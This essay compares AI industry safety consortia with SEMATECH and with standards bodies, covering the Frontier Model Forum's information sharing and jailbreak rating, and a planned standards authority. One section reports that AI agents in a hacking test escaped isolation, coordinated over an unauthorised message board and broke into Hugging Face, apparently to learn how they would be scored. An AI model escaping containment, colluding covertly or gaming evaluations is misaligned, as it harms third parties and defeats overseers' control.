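SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, is the best-known case of rivals trying to share technology they compete on. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 after losing much of their market to Japanese firms. Congress helped fund it because American weapons depended on advanced chips. The Defense Department paid just under half of an annual budget of about $200 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). The members paid the rest and lent more than half of the 400 technical staff.

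SEMATECH's founders planned to run production lines together, using memory chip designs from IBM and AT&T. In the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003), Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore recalls that some of them expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily and at first made little progress. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that members were spending far more on their own manufacturing research and would not commit their best engineers to the collective effort.

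In 1989 the consortium turned from improving members' manufacturing methods to helping the American companies that made their equipment. It had planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget in-house, but by 1991 about 48 percent went to outside research, mainly through contracts with suppliers. *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the change to an internal study showing that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival.

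Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, give a less flattering main reason: members did not want to share manufacturing methods critical to their success. The two explanations are compatible, since the suppliers' troubles gave SEMATECH something useful to do and the members' secrecy made the original plan unworkable. Better equipment helps every chip maker, and a company can help improve a machine without revealing everything it does with it.

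Under the new agenda, suppliers feared that their secrets would leak to other suppliers, so SEMATECH moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites and generally let them keep the intellectual property. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that a body founded to develop better ways of making chips was now giving cash to equipment companies.

A consortium of AI developers would probably drift the same way, towards things that all its members use but don't compete on. These might include secure computing equipment, software for running tests, and tools for outside evaluators. This work would be useful, but it would leave out how each company trains its models, and faulty training can make a model dangerous.

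One of the more valuable benefits of SEMATECH was that its members talked to each other. Members told the GAO that they had often been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. By comparing notes, they learned which solutions had already failed elsewhere. A company can't know that its competitors already know its secret until it talks to them, so AI developers may also be hiding some things for no benefit.

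Small companies took little part in these conversations. Members owed 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 percent, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3 percent. Most of the ten non-members the GAO interviewed said they stayed out mainly because they could not afford the dues. An AI safety consortium with a high flat fee would also exclude small developers, including some whose models criminals might use.

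### What SEMATECH did to research spending

Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH made its members spend more or less on research. Their "commitment" hypothesis is that companies neglect research that also helps their competitors, and a consortium obliges them to pay for it, so total spending should rise. Their "sharing" hypothesis is that companies had all been paying for the same research separately, and a consortium lets them do it once, so total spending should fall.

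Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, six of which had been members. After 1987, average research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales among members, and from 7.4 to 11.3 percent among the others. These averages could mislead because the mix of firms changed, so Irwin and Klenow allowed for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide changes in each year, each firm's age and its spending the year before. With these adjustments, membership was associated with a fall in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales.

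Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 percent of sales as the typical reduction in spending. The members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so they would have saved about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of what the industry would otherwise have spent. This reduction supports the sharing hypothesis. Irwin and Klenow argue that sharing doesn't justify a subsidy, since companies should be willing to share without one to save money.

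Their model also gives a rough idea of how much the government's money mattered. Suppose that fourteen equal members each pay in 1 percent of sales and the government doubles the total. The fund is then worth 28 percent of one member's sales. Let *θ* be the amount of its own research that a member can cut for each dollar in the fund. Its net saving, as a percentage of sales, is 28*θ* − 1. Setting this equal to 1.4 gives a *θ* of about 0.086, so each dollar in the fund replaced roughly nine cents of research at every member. Without the government's half, the net saving would be 14*θ* − 1, or only 0.2 percent of sales. On these figures, the consortium would barely have been worth joining without the subsidy. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced Moore's talk at the National Research Council, doubted that it would have formed without the government, whose involvement made companies feel that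 they could not risk being left out.

All these figures are shaky. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making chips. The published table had swapped two sets of results, and one estimate, printed as a fall of about 1 percent, was close to zero when they recalculated it. They added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates remained imprecise and varied with the companies and years included. The results suggested, as far as Flamm and Wang trusted them, that SEMATECH had reduced members' research spending "somewhat".

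Flamm and Wang put more weight on what happened when the subsidy ended in 1996: the members kept the consortium going and paid more than before. By then the members evidently thought it was worth the full price, so the 0.2 percent figure may be too low, or SEMATECH may have become more useful after its slow start. A government that wants an AI safety consortium might pay for the early years, when members are still learning what they can do together, and then let them decide whether to keep it.

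Getting the same research for less money clearly benefits a chip maker, but it may not benefit AI safety. Suppose six developers each spend $30 million a year on similar tests for biological weapons risks. If they replace these with one shared set of tests costing $60 million a year, each pays $10 million and saves $20 million. The public benefits if the developers spend the savings on other safety work, but may lose if they spend them on faster training, which leaves less time to make each new model safe.

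Duplicated tests can also catch more flaws. Suppose all six companies' models have the same hidden flaw, and any one set of tests has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If the companies share one set, they will miss the flaw 20 percent of the time. If they use six sets whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all six miss it is 0.2⁶, or less than 1 in 10,000, and whichever company finds it can warn the rest. The mistakes of real tests would overlap more, but a consortium that shares its results and keeps several competing tests may still protect the public better than one that saves its members the most money.

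### When the foreigners came in

At first SEMATECH admitted only American-owned companies, and in 1988 it turned away a Japanese firm with operations in the United States. Its members became more welcoming to foreign firms when they faced a cost they did not want to bear alone. In the mid-1990s, chip makers were preparing to cut their chips from larger silicon discs, 300 millimetres across, and developing the new equipment would cost more than $10 billion. Intel and IBM had each led a similar change before and found that being first was not worth the expense.

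Ham and colleagues describe an international subsidiary that SEMATECH set up with thirteen members from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. The subsidiary received no government money and had a narrow job, mostly evaluating suppliers' machines. Early plans called for a budget of up to $100 million a year, but the companies settled on $26 million for the first eighteen months.

Ten Japanese companies formed a separate consortium with close links to their own government's research projects. The two groups still agreed to accept only two designs for the containers that carry the discs through a factory, down from ten in the previous generation. American and Chinese AI developers might agree on something equally limited, such as a common format for reporting dangerous flaws, without joining the same organisation or showing each other how they build their models.

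## What have AI industry consortia done so far?

The main consortium of AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a congressional committee in June, lists the same six members. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

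### Who runs the Forum and who pays for it

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum pays a fee and has one seat on its board. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, although its *Our mission* page states that it does not lobby. In *Our purpose*, part of the 2023 launch announcement, the founders promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds. The Forum's later description of its governance doesn't mention this board, so people outside the companies seem to have no formal say in the Forum's decisions.

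At least four of the Frontier Model Forum's six board members work on policy or public affairs, judging by the job titles in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). They are well placed to approve a joint document, but a head of global affairs probably can't promise that their company will delay a training run.

To join the Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore be almost a year behind the leaders and still qualify.

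The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the safety conditions for joining. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for dealing with those risks, and support outside evaluations. It must also have a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. This requirement is the closest the Forum comes to limiting the pace of development, and a company can meet it without ever having delayed a release. Members also commit to at least three years of funding, which gives each of them some reason to expect the others to return a favour.

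The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal shares of the 2025 figure, each contributed $500,000. By comparison, SEMATECH had about $200 million a year, and in six months METR raised more than twenty times the Forum's 2025 revenue. With $3 million, the Forum can pay for lawyers, meetings and a secure channel, but not for a laboratory that tests every member's models.

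### Common tests and a scale for jailbreaks

Much of the Forum's published work is guidance. By the end of July 2026 it had released 18 short papers and five longer technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for biological risks and securing AI agents. A May 2025 paper describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for more testing or stronger safeguards. Another sorts the results of biological tests into those that developers should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private.

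The Forum also manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, to which its four founding members and several philanthropists contributed. A grant helped the research group SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Another grantee wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons but had not yet released them, pending a review of whether they would help an attacker.

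In November 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks that get round a model's safeguards against hacking. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system that software companies use to rank security flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak on four things:

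- how much capability it gives an attacker
- how wide a range of tasks it unlocks
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

A jailbreak that takes an expert several days and produces a textbook explanation of an old attack would presumably rate low, while one that anyone can paste into a chat window to get working attack code would rate high. Without a common scale, two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently, and either may spend a week fixing a minor problem before addressing a serious one.

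Anthropic had earlier published a draft scale of its own, developed with partners in Glasswing, its project to help defenders find software flaws. A consortium's scale has a better chance of adoption, since no company has to accept a rival's. But the Forum's scale is useful only if different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The Forum was still testing whether they do, and invited public comments until 21 December 2026. The framework leaves each developer to decide how quickly to fix a jailbreak, however high its rating.

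### The information-sharing agreement

On 28 March 2025, 20 months after its launch, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information, which had been part of its mandate from the beginning. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers spent the previous year defining what they could share and arranging legal protection. In the meantime, the Forum took the easier step of making sure that the right researchers at other companies heard about the jailbreaks Anthropic published and OpenAI's published reports on attackers.

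The agreement covers three categories. The last column of the table is an estimate based on the theory of know-how trading and does not come from the Forum.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What a company risks by telling its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, tampering with training data | Some embarrassment |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate models, and their methods | Very little |
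| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting autonomously | Possibly a lot, because a new ability may reveal how far ahead the company is |

Only members receive the information. The agreement legally protects members who share it but doesn't require them to, so a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model can lawfully keep that to itself. Members may therefore still be tempted to free-ride by reading the others' reports and writing few of their own.

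The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to limit what recipients may do with a report. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. Every use must serve safety or security. In von Hippel's terms, this rule reduces Δ*R*, the competitive advantage a company gives up by sharing, because a rival may not use the report to build a better product.

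That protection works better for some reports than for others. A list of an attacker's accounts is useful for little besides blocking the attacker. But if a company reports that its model learned to break into computers after a particular kind of training, a rival's engineer who reads the report can't forget it when planning the next model, and the company would have great difficulty proving that the engineer had used it.

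### What the Forum reports about results

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* says that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the exchange to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. In May the Forum said that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

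The Forum has not published figures or examples that would let outsiders judge these improvements. They can't tell how many reports the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or how long warnings took to arrive. Some secrecy is necessary, because a description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but the Forum could publish a yearly count of reports in each category without that risk. It could also ask every recipient of a report whether it already knew about the problem. If a member often answered yes but had seldom warned anyone, the others would have grounds to suspect it of free-riding.

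The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore sharing with governments. It wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report incidents. It argues that companies will share less if telling a colleague about a near miss also triggers a report to a regulator. This argument is convenient for the members, but it is plausible for near misses and early warning signs, which people tend to hide when they expect punishment. A government could meet the objection by requiring reports only of serious incidents and leaving the rest to the voluntary channel, which is roughly the division the Forum proposes.

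### When the threat is a copycat

Members have a strong commercial interest in threat reports about adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The technique has many legitimate uses, but the Forum calls it adversarial when a company sends huge numbers of questions to a competitor's model, against its terms of service, and trains on the replies. Meserole told Congress that this transfers the teacher's abilities to the student without the teacher's safeguards, and that if the company then releases the student openly, anyone can misuse it.

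On 12 February 2026, Forum member Google published a report on adversarial distillation, and OpenAI, another member, wrote to a congressional committee about it. Anthropic, also a member, published its own account on 23 February. The Frontier Model Forum released a paper on the subject the same day, according to its *Publications* page. Members also exchanged information about such copying during 2026. In June, Meserole asked the government to clarify which security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

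A company gains by warning its rivals about someone copying their models, even if they never return the favour. Suppose Anthropic spots a group of accounts that a copier is using, and the copier has a 50 percent chance of succeeding with OpenAI's model instead. If it succeeds, it will sell a cheap product that costs Anthropic $10 million in sales, so Anthropic's expected loss is $5 million. If a warning to OpenAI would halve the copier's chances, sending it is worth $2.5 million to Anthropic. By contrast, Anthropic would lose by sharing a report about a new training method that makes agents dangerously independent, since the same method may help OpenAI build a better agent.

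The events of 2026 are consistent with the idea that firms share more readily when doing so serves both safety and profit. They don't prove it, because the Forum publishes no figures by category, and copying is a real safety problem as well as a commercial one. Still, the incentives suggest that a voluntary exchange will be strongest on threats from outsiders and weakest on dangers that arise in members' own training. SEMATECH's members similarly avoided the manufacturing methods they competed on.

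### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would be scored.

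The Forum's arrangements were poorly suited to such an event. Hugging Face was not a member, so it was outside the information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers models that act autonomously, so OpenAI could have warned the other members, but it had no duty to. In the paper it published two months earlier, the Forum had described incident response as mainly a job for the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams. It advised companies to write plans, rehearse them and get to know outside parties in advance. That advice is sensible, but it assumes one company is in charge, whereas in this case OpenAI had the most information about the attackers and Hugging Face had to repair the damage.

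A standing body for joint response could have had an emergency contact at Hugging Face before the attack, passed OpenAI's records to Hugging Face's security staff, and made sure both companies preserved evidence. It could also have told every other developer running similar tests to check whether its own agents could escape. Suppose five others ran such tests, each with a 10 percent chance of a similar escape in the following month. The chance of at least one more escape would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If a quick warning cut each developer's risk to 2 percent, that chance would fall to 10 percent.

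Such a body could not have kept the agents inside the test, because that depended on OpenAI's own isolation and monitoring. It would also have needed authority agreed beforehand to do much, because a developer in the middle of an important evaluation might ignore a suggestion to stop, particularly if the warning came from a competitor.

Isaak Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) argues that this weakness is general. Developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, through tests and conditions for release, and neglect the ability to respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives, because whoever invests in joint response bears the cost while the benefits are spread across the industry and the public. The proposed remedies, drawn from fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, include commitments made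 in advance, shared procedures and a permanent place to coordinate.

To illustrate the incentive problem, suppose a response centre would cost $6 million a year and reduce expected losses by $1.5 million for each of six developers and by $30 million for everyone else. No developer would pay for it alone. If all six share the cost, each pays $1 million and gains a net $500,000, but each would still prefer the other five to pay. A consortium can solve that by serving only companies that pay fees, although it would be unwise to exclude anyone in an emergency.

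Now suppose a better centre would cost $20 million and double all the benefits. The developers would not build it, because they would gain only $18 million between them, although the public would gain another $60 million. Even a consortium that works perfectly for its members will tend to choose too small a centre unless a government or philanthropist pays part of the cost.

### From a White House order to SAFA

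Three of the Forum's members have been planning a second organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) dates his proposal to 14 July 2026. Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the government might soon agree on something similar.

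The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed it publicly. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but went ahead with plans for a standards authority without it. As of early December, nobody had reported the authority's launch.

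SAFA's planned functions go further than the Forum's. It would support tests by outsiders before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific standards of practice, and decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs. The last two could make promises easier to compare, because auditors could use a common standard to judge whether each company had kept its promise.

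Meserole had told Congress in June that, for sharing information, building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. The Forum already has channels for this, but it does not audit its members. Adding that role might make them more guarded when sharing information, because an engineer will describe a failure less frankly to an organisation that may later mark the company down for it. This is a fair reason to keep auditing in a separate body.

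### What the planners had not settled

SAFA's enforcement powers were still undefined in late September. This matters less if the developers are in an assurance game, where SAFA could help without punishing anyone, because reliable audits would make each firm more confident that its rivals were being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, SAFA would also need a way to penalize firms.

Expulsion is the obvious penalty for a private body to impose, but it is effective only if membership is valuable. Membership might be valuable if large customers, insurers or government buyers required a SAFA certificate. Otherwise, a developer about to make an important release could leave. Stockbrokers who deal with the American public don't have that choice, since the law generally requires them to belong to FINRA.

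Another open question was whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this work. Some people in SAFA's working group thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to add further tests. CAISI's director had also resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). But the government remained involved in testing, and in August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

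Two testers may catch flaws that one would miss, but they may also disagree, and then somebody has to decide which result counts. If SAFA passed a model that CAISI considered dangerous, the developer would cite SAFA. An agreement to delay a release if either body warned against it would prevent this, but it would also make delays more frequent. Neither the companies nor the White House had agreed to such a rule.

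SAFA's independence will also depend on the people who run it. 李 reports that the people being discussed as leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The planners had not yet approached everyone. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but METR might seek SAFA's approval as an auditor, and OpenAI would be one of the companies audited. SAFA would therefore need rules about who recuses themselves from which decisions.

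### Who would be in, and who would be out

Critics worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, with the largest developers writing rules that their competitors, especially makers of open models, have little chance to influence. Aidan Gomez of Cohere similarly complained of a "cartel". The concern is partly about cost, since a $5 million audit is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. It is also about the rules themselves, which might require developers to watch for misuse and withdraw a model if something goes wrong. A company can do that with a model on its own servers, but not with one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

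The plan's scope partly answers the first concern. SAFA would assess only models above some capability threshold, so a small company with a modest model would pay nothing. The planners also did not expect the first round to include Meta or many open-model developers. Supporters can also argue that any company able to build a frontier model has already spent far more on computing power than an audit would cost.

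Leaving these developers out creates other problems. SAFA would define the threshold, so three companies could decide when a competitor has to follow their rules. If a dangerous open model fell just below the threshold, or its developer refused to take part, criminals could more easily use it in place of the models held to the strictest standards. And if customers came to expect a certificate, exempt companies might want to be assessed but be unable to.

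Other critics doubt the whole approach. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. A person who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum's record partly supports that remark, since after three years outsiders still can't tell how much its members share. SAFA could avoid the same doubt by publishing who submitted to which tests, who refused and what the auditors found. It could also give board seats to smaller developers, makers of open models and people from outside the industry. The Forum's founders promised a weaker version of this in 2023.

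## How well do standards bodies work among competitors?

A standards body is an organisation in which interested parties agree on common technical specifications or procedures. SAFA's planners want it to write standards for frontier developers, and engineers in other industries have long written standards with their competitors. *Compatibility Standards and the Market for Telecommunications Services* (Besen and Saloner, 1988) reports that more than 100,000 people were taking part in the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) by 1985. Most research on these bodies concerns compatibility standards, which let one company's products work with another's.

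### How a committee reaches agreement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards the internet runs on. Engineers who see a problem ask to form a working group, and a steering group of about twenty experienced members decides whether to approve it. Anyone may then submit a draft. Participants argue about it by email and at three meetings a year, and the draft expires after six months if nobody revises it.

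The chair decides when the group has reached "rough consensus", which in practice means support from well over 51 percent of active participants. The chair then asks for any last objections. The steering group reviews the draft, invites objections from the whole IETF and publishes the standard if it is satisfied.

ISO votes more formally. In the 1980s, 75 percent of the national members taking part in a technical committee had to approve a draft, and two or more negative votes received special consideration. Besen and Saloner suggest that such bodies rarely require unanimity because any member could then block a standard until the others paid for its support.

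Participants bear much of the cost, mainly in staff time. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, note that some bodies admit anyone while others charge high fees and limit membership to selected firms. Even a committee that charges no fee may attract nobody, for the same reason that no developer would pay for a joint response centre alone. However, a company that badly needs a standard may develop it alone. If a common format for AI incident reports cost $500,000 in engineers' time and were worth $600,000 to one developer, that developer might do all the work and let the others use the result.

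Besen and Saloner predict how a committee will behave based on how much its members want any common standard and how strongly each prefers a particular one.

| | Weak preference for one standard | Strong preference for one standard |
|---|---|---|
| Members badly want a standard | Experts look for the best technical answer | Companies bargain and form coalitions |
| Members have little interest in a standard | Nobody does the work unless a government steps in | Stalemate |

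A format for threat reports probably belongs in the top left, since developers need to read one another's warnings and care little how the fields are arranged. A test that models must pass before release belongs on the right, because each company would prefer a test that its own models pass.

### Committees, market leaders and both together

Companies can also settle on a standard without a committee, if one commits to a design and the others follow. Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, compared this kind of market leadership with committee negotiation and with a hybrid that allows both. They found that a committee is more likely to produce a common standard but takes longer.

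A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two developers have each designed a format for safety tests. If both adopt the same one, its designer gets 5 and the other gets 3. If each keeps its own, both get 1. Each round of delay reduces all later payoffs by 10 percent.

In the market, each firm decides in each round whether to launch its own format or wait. If only one launches, the other follows. If both launch, they are stuck with two formats. Let *p* be the chance that the rival launches. Launching is worth 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Waiting is worth 3 if the rival launches, and otherwise leads to the same choice a round later, so its value is 3*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)(5 − 4*p*). The two values are equal when *p* is 5/9. Neither firm can then gain by changing its behaviour, and there is a 31 percent chance in each round that both launch.

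In the committee, each firm insists on its own format or gives way. If both insist or both give way, they meet again. Insisting risks only delay, so both firms hold out longer, but they never end up with two formats. In the hybrid, a firm may launch, insist or give way in each round. These results come from the same method of calculation.

| | Market | Committee | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a common format | 62% | 100% | 68% |
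| Average number of rounds | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Value to each firm | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.98 |

Farrell and Saloner likewise found that the hybrid improves on the committee. Kretschmer and Muehlfeld (2004), in *Co-opetition in standard-setting*, explain that the hybrid gives firms two chances to coordinate each period, so they agree more often than in the market alone and sooner than in the committee alone. In the example, the hybrid's advantage is larger when delay reduces value more. If each round of delay reduces value by 30 percent instead of 10, the committee's value falls to 2.71 and the hybrid's only to 2.89.

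These values cover only the two firms. The hybrid still leaves them with different formats about a third of the time. If regulators then can't compare the firms' results, the public may prefer the slow committee.

Kretschmer and Muehlfeld think a mixture of this kind helped the compact disc succeed. Philips and Sony agreed in 1979 to develop a digital audio disc together. They fixed their specifications in a document called the Redbook in June 1980, ten months before an industry conference was due to choose a standard, and soon began licensing the technology at fairly low rates. Matsushita, whose subsidiary JVC had a competing system, announced support for the Philips and Sony disc in January 1981. The conference approved both systems in April, but JVC's never reached the market. By comparison, standards at the IEEE, an engineering association, took seven years on average.

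An AI developer could similarly publish a complete test, let its rivals use it for free and offer it to a committee. The others would have something definite to accept or improve, though they might suspect that the test favoured the developer's own models. A neutral party could also help by breaking a deadlock, even without knowing which proposal is best. In a model by Farrell and Simcoe (2009), this can work better than either leaving the committee alone or choosing a proposal at random immediately, because the members have some time to reveal which proposals are strong but can't hold out forever.

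### When the internet became a business

The IETF began in 1986 with mostly academic and government researchers. As the internet became commercial, companies sent more people, and their share of participants grew from about half in 1993 to over 80 percent in 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, final version 2012) used this change to measure how commercial stakes affect how long a committee takes to set a standard.

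Simcoe collected 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups had considered between 1993 and 2003, and counted the days from each draft's first submission to its last revision. For each group, he also calculated what he called the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of organisations on its mailing list that were commercial, judging by their email addresses.

A simple comparison of commercial and academic groups could mislead, because commercial groups might also tackle harder technical problems. As a control, Simcoe therefore used drafts that the IETF publishes for information or experiment without endorsing them. These go through the same procedure, often in the same group, but companies have little reason to fight over them because nobody has to comply. Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for these drafts.

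The gap between standards and unendorsed documents widened by 7.8 days for each percentage point of commercial participation. Simcoe multiplies this by the 30-point rise over the period and concludes that commercialisation added about eight months to a typical standard. But the gap widened partly because unendorsed documents tended to move slightly faster in more commercial groups. For standards alone, Simcoe found an increase of 4.2 days per point, which would add about four months over the same rise.

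The effect was strongest for standards close to applications, where technology was changing fastest and companies had products to protect. Drafts with academic or non-profit authors also had a gap about five months wider than others. Simcoe suggests that these authors usually cared about only one or two standards, so they were less able to offer companies support on other standards in return. University researchers who propose a test for frontier models may have the same difficulty.

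Some of the delay may have been worthwhile. In Simcoe's theory, proposals improve while the committee argues. An earlier version of the paper found that standards received more citations when they took longer. But important standards may attract both more argument and more citations, so the finding is weak evidence that arguing improves standards.

For AI developers, the average of 774 days is as worrying as the extra months. If a committee took two years to agree on a test of hacking ability, the models being tested would be several generations newer than those it had in mind when it started. Farrell and Simcoe describe two ways to save time. A committee can start before companies have committed to different designs, or it can standardise only the parts on which members agree. For example, developers could agree quickly on how to record a test's conditions and results, and leave the harder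 question of what score is too dangerous until later.

### Choosing a friendly judge

A company that dislikes one standards body may be able to take its proposal to another. Lerner and Tirole (2006) analyse this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, a sponsor wants users to adopt its technology, but users can't judge its quality themselves. The sponsor therefore asks a certifier to study the technology and decide whether to endorse it. Certifiers differ in how much they favour the sponsor's interests over users', and the sponsor picks the friendliest one whose endorsement will still persuade users.

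Suppose a sponsor's proposal is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 10, and customers will adopt it only if they expect a quality of at least 7. A standards body that endorses everything above 4 is just strict enough, because the proposals it endorses average 7. The sponsor won't choose a stricter body, which would be more likely to reject its proposal. If another sponsor's proposals are known to range evenly from 4 to 14, customers expect a quality of 9 before anyone has checked, so that sponsor can use the most lenient body available.

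This implies that the bodies friendliest to sponsors may endorse the best technologies, because sponsors of weaker technologies need a strict judge and may also have to offer users concessions, such as cheap licences. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005; journal version 2007) tested both predictions on the rules of real standards bodies. The study found that bodies friendlier to sponsors required fewer concessions from them, and that sponsors with better standards tended to choose friendlier bodies. The link between friendliness and concessions was weaker where sponsors had only a few bodies to choose from.

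These results are less reassuring for safety. In the model, a sponsor can't choose a body that is too lenient because customers would refuse the product. But customers put little pressure on AI developers over harm to strangers, so a lenient certificate may satisfy them as well as a strict one. If several bodies certified frontier models, developers could choose the most lenient without losing sales, unless insurers or government buyers insisted on a stricter one.

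### Who joined whom over UNIX

Companies may also create rival standards bodies. In the 1980s, computer makers sold incompatible versions of UNIX, an operating system that AT&T had developed. European manufacturers formed a group called X/Open with two American companies, hoping to agree on a common version before IBM could impose its own. In 1988 the industry split into two larger alliances. AT&T and Sun led one, while IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard backed the other.

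Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, tried to explain how nine companies chose between competing alliances. They assumed that a company wants to join a large alliance, because its standard is more likely to win, but prefers one without its rivals, especially its closest ones. They looked for stable arrangements, in which no company would gain by switching sides alone. One they found came close to the companies' actual choices.

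Suppose that companies A and B are close rivals, as are C and D, and that all other pairs are distant rivals. A company gains 10 from each partner in its alliance but loses 12 if the partner is a close rival and 2 if it is a distant one, so a close rival is worth −2 as a partner and a distant one 8. If A allies with C, and B with D, each company gets 8. Any company that moved to the other alliance would get only 6, so none moves. Yet if all four belonged to a single alliance, each would get 14. Two alliances can persist even when every member would be better off in one, because no company can merge them by moving alone. The UNIX alliances did not combine until 1994.

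Under this theory, it is notable that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned SAFA together, because they are close rivals. They may believe that a body without all three would have too little influence to be worth joining. The theory also suggests that Meta and the makers of open models, whom the planners did not expect in the first round, might form a second body and write standards better suited to models that anyone can download.

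### Standards that companies would rather evade

Companies usually follow a compatibility standard, such as USB, without anyone checking. In the example of the two test formats, a firm that abandoned the common one would get a payoff of 1 instead of at least 3. This is partly why Simcoe chose the IETF, where he could study bargaining without also having to study enforcement.

A developer that secretly breaks a safety standard, by contrast, can release its model sooner without customers noticing the violation. This also affects negotiations. Companies fight over a compatibility standard because they expect to have to follow it. They may quickly accept a strict safety standard if they expect nobody to check compliance, and argue for years over a milder one with serious inspections. A fast, unanimous vote for a safety standard is therefore weak evidence that companies will follow it.

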